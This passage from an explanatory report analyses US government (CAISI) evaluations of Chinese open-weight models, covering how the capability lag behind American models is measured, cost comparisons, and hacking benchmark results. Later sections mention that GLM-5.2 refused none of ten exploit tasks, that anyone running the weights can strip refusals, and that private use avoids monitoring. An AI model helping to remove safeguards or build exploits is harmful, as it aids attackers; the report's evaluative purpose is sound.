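where θᵢ is the model's capability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, which makes it possible to compare models that took different sets of tests. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

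CAISI reports capability on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10. The right-hand column below converts each score into the model's chance of solving a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time.

| Model | Capability score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 76% |
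| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 43% |

The lag is then

lag = date of the new model − date when American models reached the same score

V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, released roughly eight months earlier. For each country, CAISI also fits a straight line through the scores of successive leading models. The typical lag, measured as the horizontal distance between the American and Chinese lines, was also about eight months.

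Using a line avoids a problem with matching individual models, which is that the lag depends on how the match is chosen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American models scored 800 in August and 900 in December, and an open model scores 890 the following June. Its nearest match is the December model, which implies a lag of 6 months. The last American model it equalled or beat came out in August, which implies 10 months. A straight line between the two American models reaches 890 in late November, which gives a lag of about 6.4 months.

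### What the lag depends on

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. In CAISI's results, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old, so how far behind it was depended on the benchmarks. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on science olympiad problems and all three mathematics benchmarks, but fell well behind on hacking, abstract reasoning and a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language.

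This disagreement is much larger than the statistical error. American models gained about 460 points in the roughly eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro was 28 points either way, equal to about half a month of progress at that rate.

The result also changes with the date of the comparison. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026. By mid-September the unchanged model had fallen to ninth because newer models had come out.

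Reporting a baseline as a lag rather than a score has some advantages. Readers can understand a lag without knowing the benchmarks, and it estimates the "policymaking runway" that NTIA wanted to track.

However, the baseline in this calculation is the closed American frontier, so the lag doesn't measure what a release adds to existing open models. A model eight months behind GPT-5.5 could still be the best one available for download. Even if the lag stays at eight months, Chinese developers should match GPT-5.5 around the end of 2026, and the harm people could do with downloaded models may grow.

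The American and Chinese models in the comparison may not be independent. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation. If the agencies are right, releasing a closed model in the United States helps raise the baseline set by open models some months later.

Much of the interest in the lag comes from the debate about competition with China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* discusses the argument that America's lead limits how far it can slow AI development. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. A government deciding whether to restrict a particular open model would need a different threshold, based on what the model lets people do.

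### The cost reference for V4 Pro

CAISI compared V4 Pro's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after it excluded those that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (a token is a short piece of text, the unit developers use to set prices). V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. This reversed the 2025 finding that DeepSeek cost more.

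GPT-5.4 mini is a defensible match for V4 Pro, since its capability score is only 51 points lower, about the size of the combined margin of error. But screening out expensive models means that DeepSeek is compared with its toughest competitor on price. A buyer who currently pays for GPT-5.5 would probably save more by switching to V4 Pro but get worse results on difficult work.

The calculation also covers only tasks that both models solved and leaves out money spent on failed attempts, which matters for hard tasks and for anyone who plans to try an attack repeatedly. Like the 2025 comparison, it uses the developers' listed prices, so it doesn't measure the cost to someone who runs the weights privately to avoid monitoring.

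### GLM-5.2, June 2026

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6 from February 2026, which implies a lag of four months. The overall figure alone would therefore have overstated GLM-5.2's lag in hacking, the skill that most concerns security officials.

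CAISI's estimate of Chinese developers' overall lag fell from eight months with V4 Pro to six with GLM-5.2, but CAISI had changed the tests in between. The 15 benchmarks behind GLM-5.2's score do not include ARC-AGI-2, the abstract reasoning test on which V4 Pro had trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points. ARC-AGI-2 had carried up to a fifth of the weight because it was the only current test in its field. Removing it may account for part of the improvement.

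The table shows CAISI's results for hacking and software engineering, as percentages.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |

GLM-5.2 offered little or no improvement in software engineering over V4 Pro, an open model that people could already download. GLM-5.2 scored about 7 points higher on CTF-Archive, though CAISI had estimated V4 Pro's score from only some of the tasks. CAISI gives no V4 Pro score for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known browser flaw into a working attack, so the table doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 added there.

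CAISI switched off the developers' external filters on the closed models for the capability tests, to measure what the models could do, and left them on for the safeguard tests, to match what ordinary users get. This distinction is clearer than in the 2025 summary, and it shows a problem with using the lag to judge misuse. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench without filters, but the public gets the filtered version. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit tasks in the safeguard tests. An attacker who cannot get past Anthropic's filters might therefore achieve more with GLM-5.2 than with a far more capable closed model.

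GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried, and it refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI described these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs the weights can remove its refusals. CAISI did not test any model with its refusals removed. GLM-5.2's capability scores could also be too low for judging misuse, because CAISI did not give it the kind of further training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss.

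### Kimi K3, July 2026

On 23 July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a joint study of another open-weight model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

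Shen notes that the American models were unnamed. The 44-point gap suggests that Kimi K3 was far from the frontier, but readers can't calculate how many months behind it was without the other models' release dates. They also can't tell whether attackers had access to those models. If the public could not use them, the 76.2% measures what American developers had achieved, and a weaker model that anyone can download could still have added to the risk.
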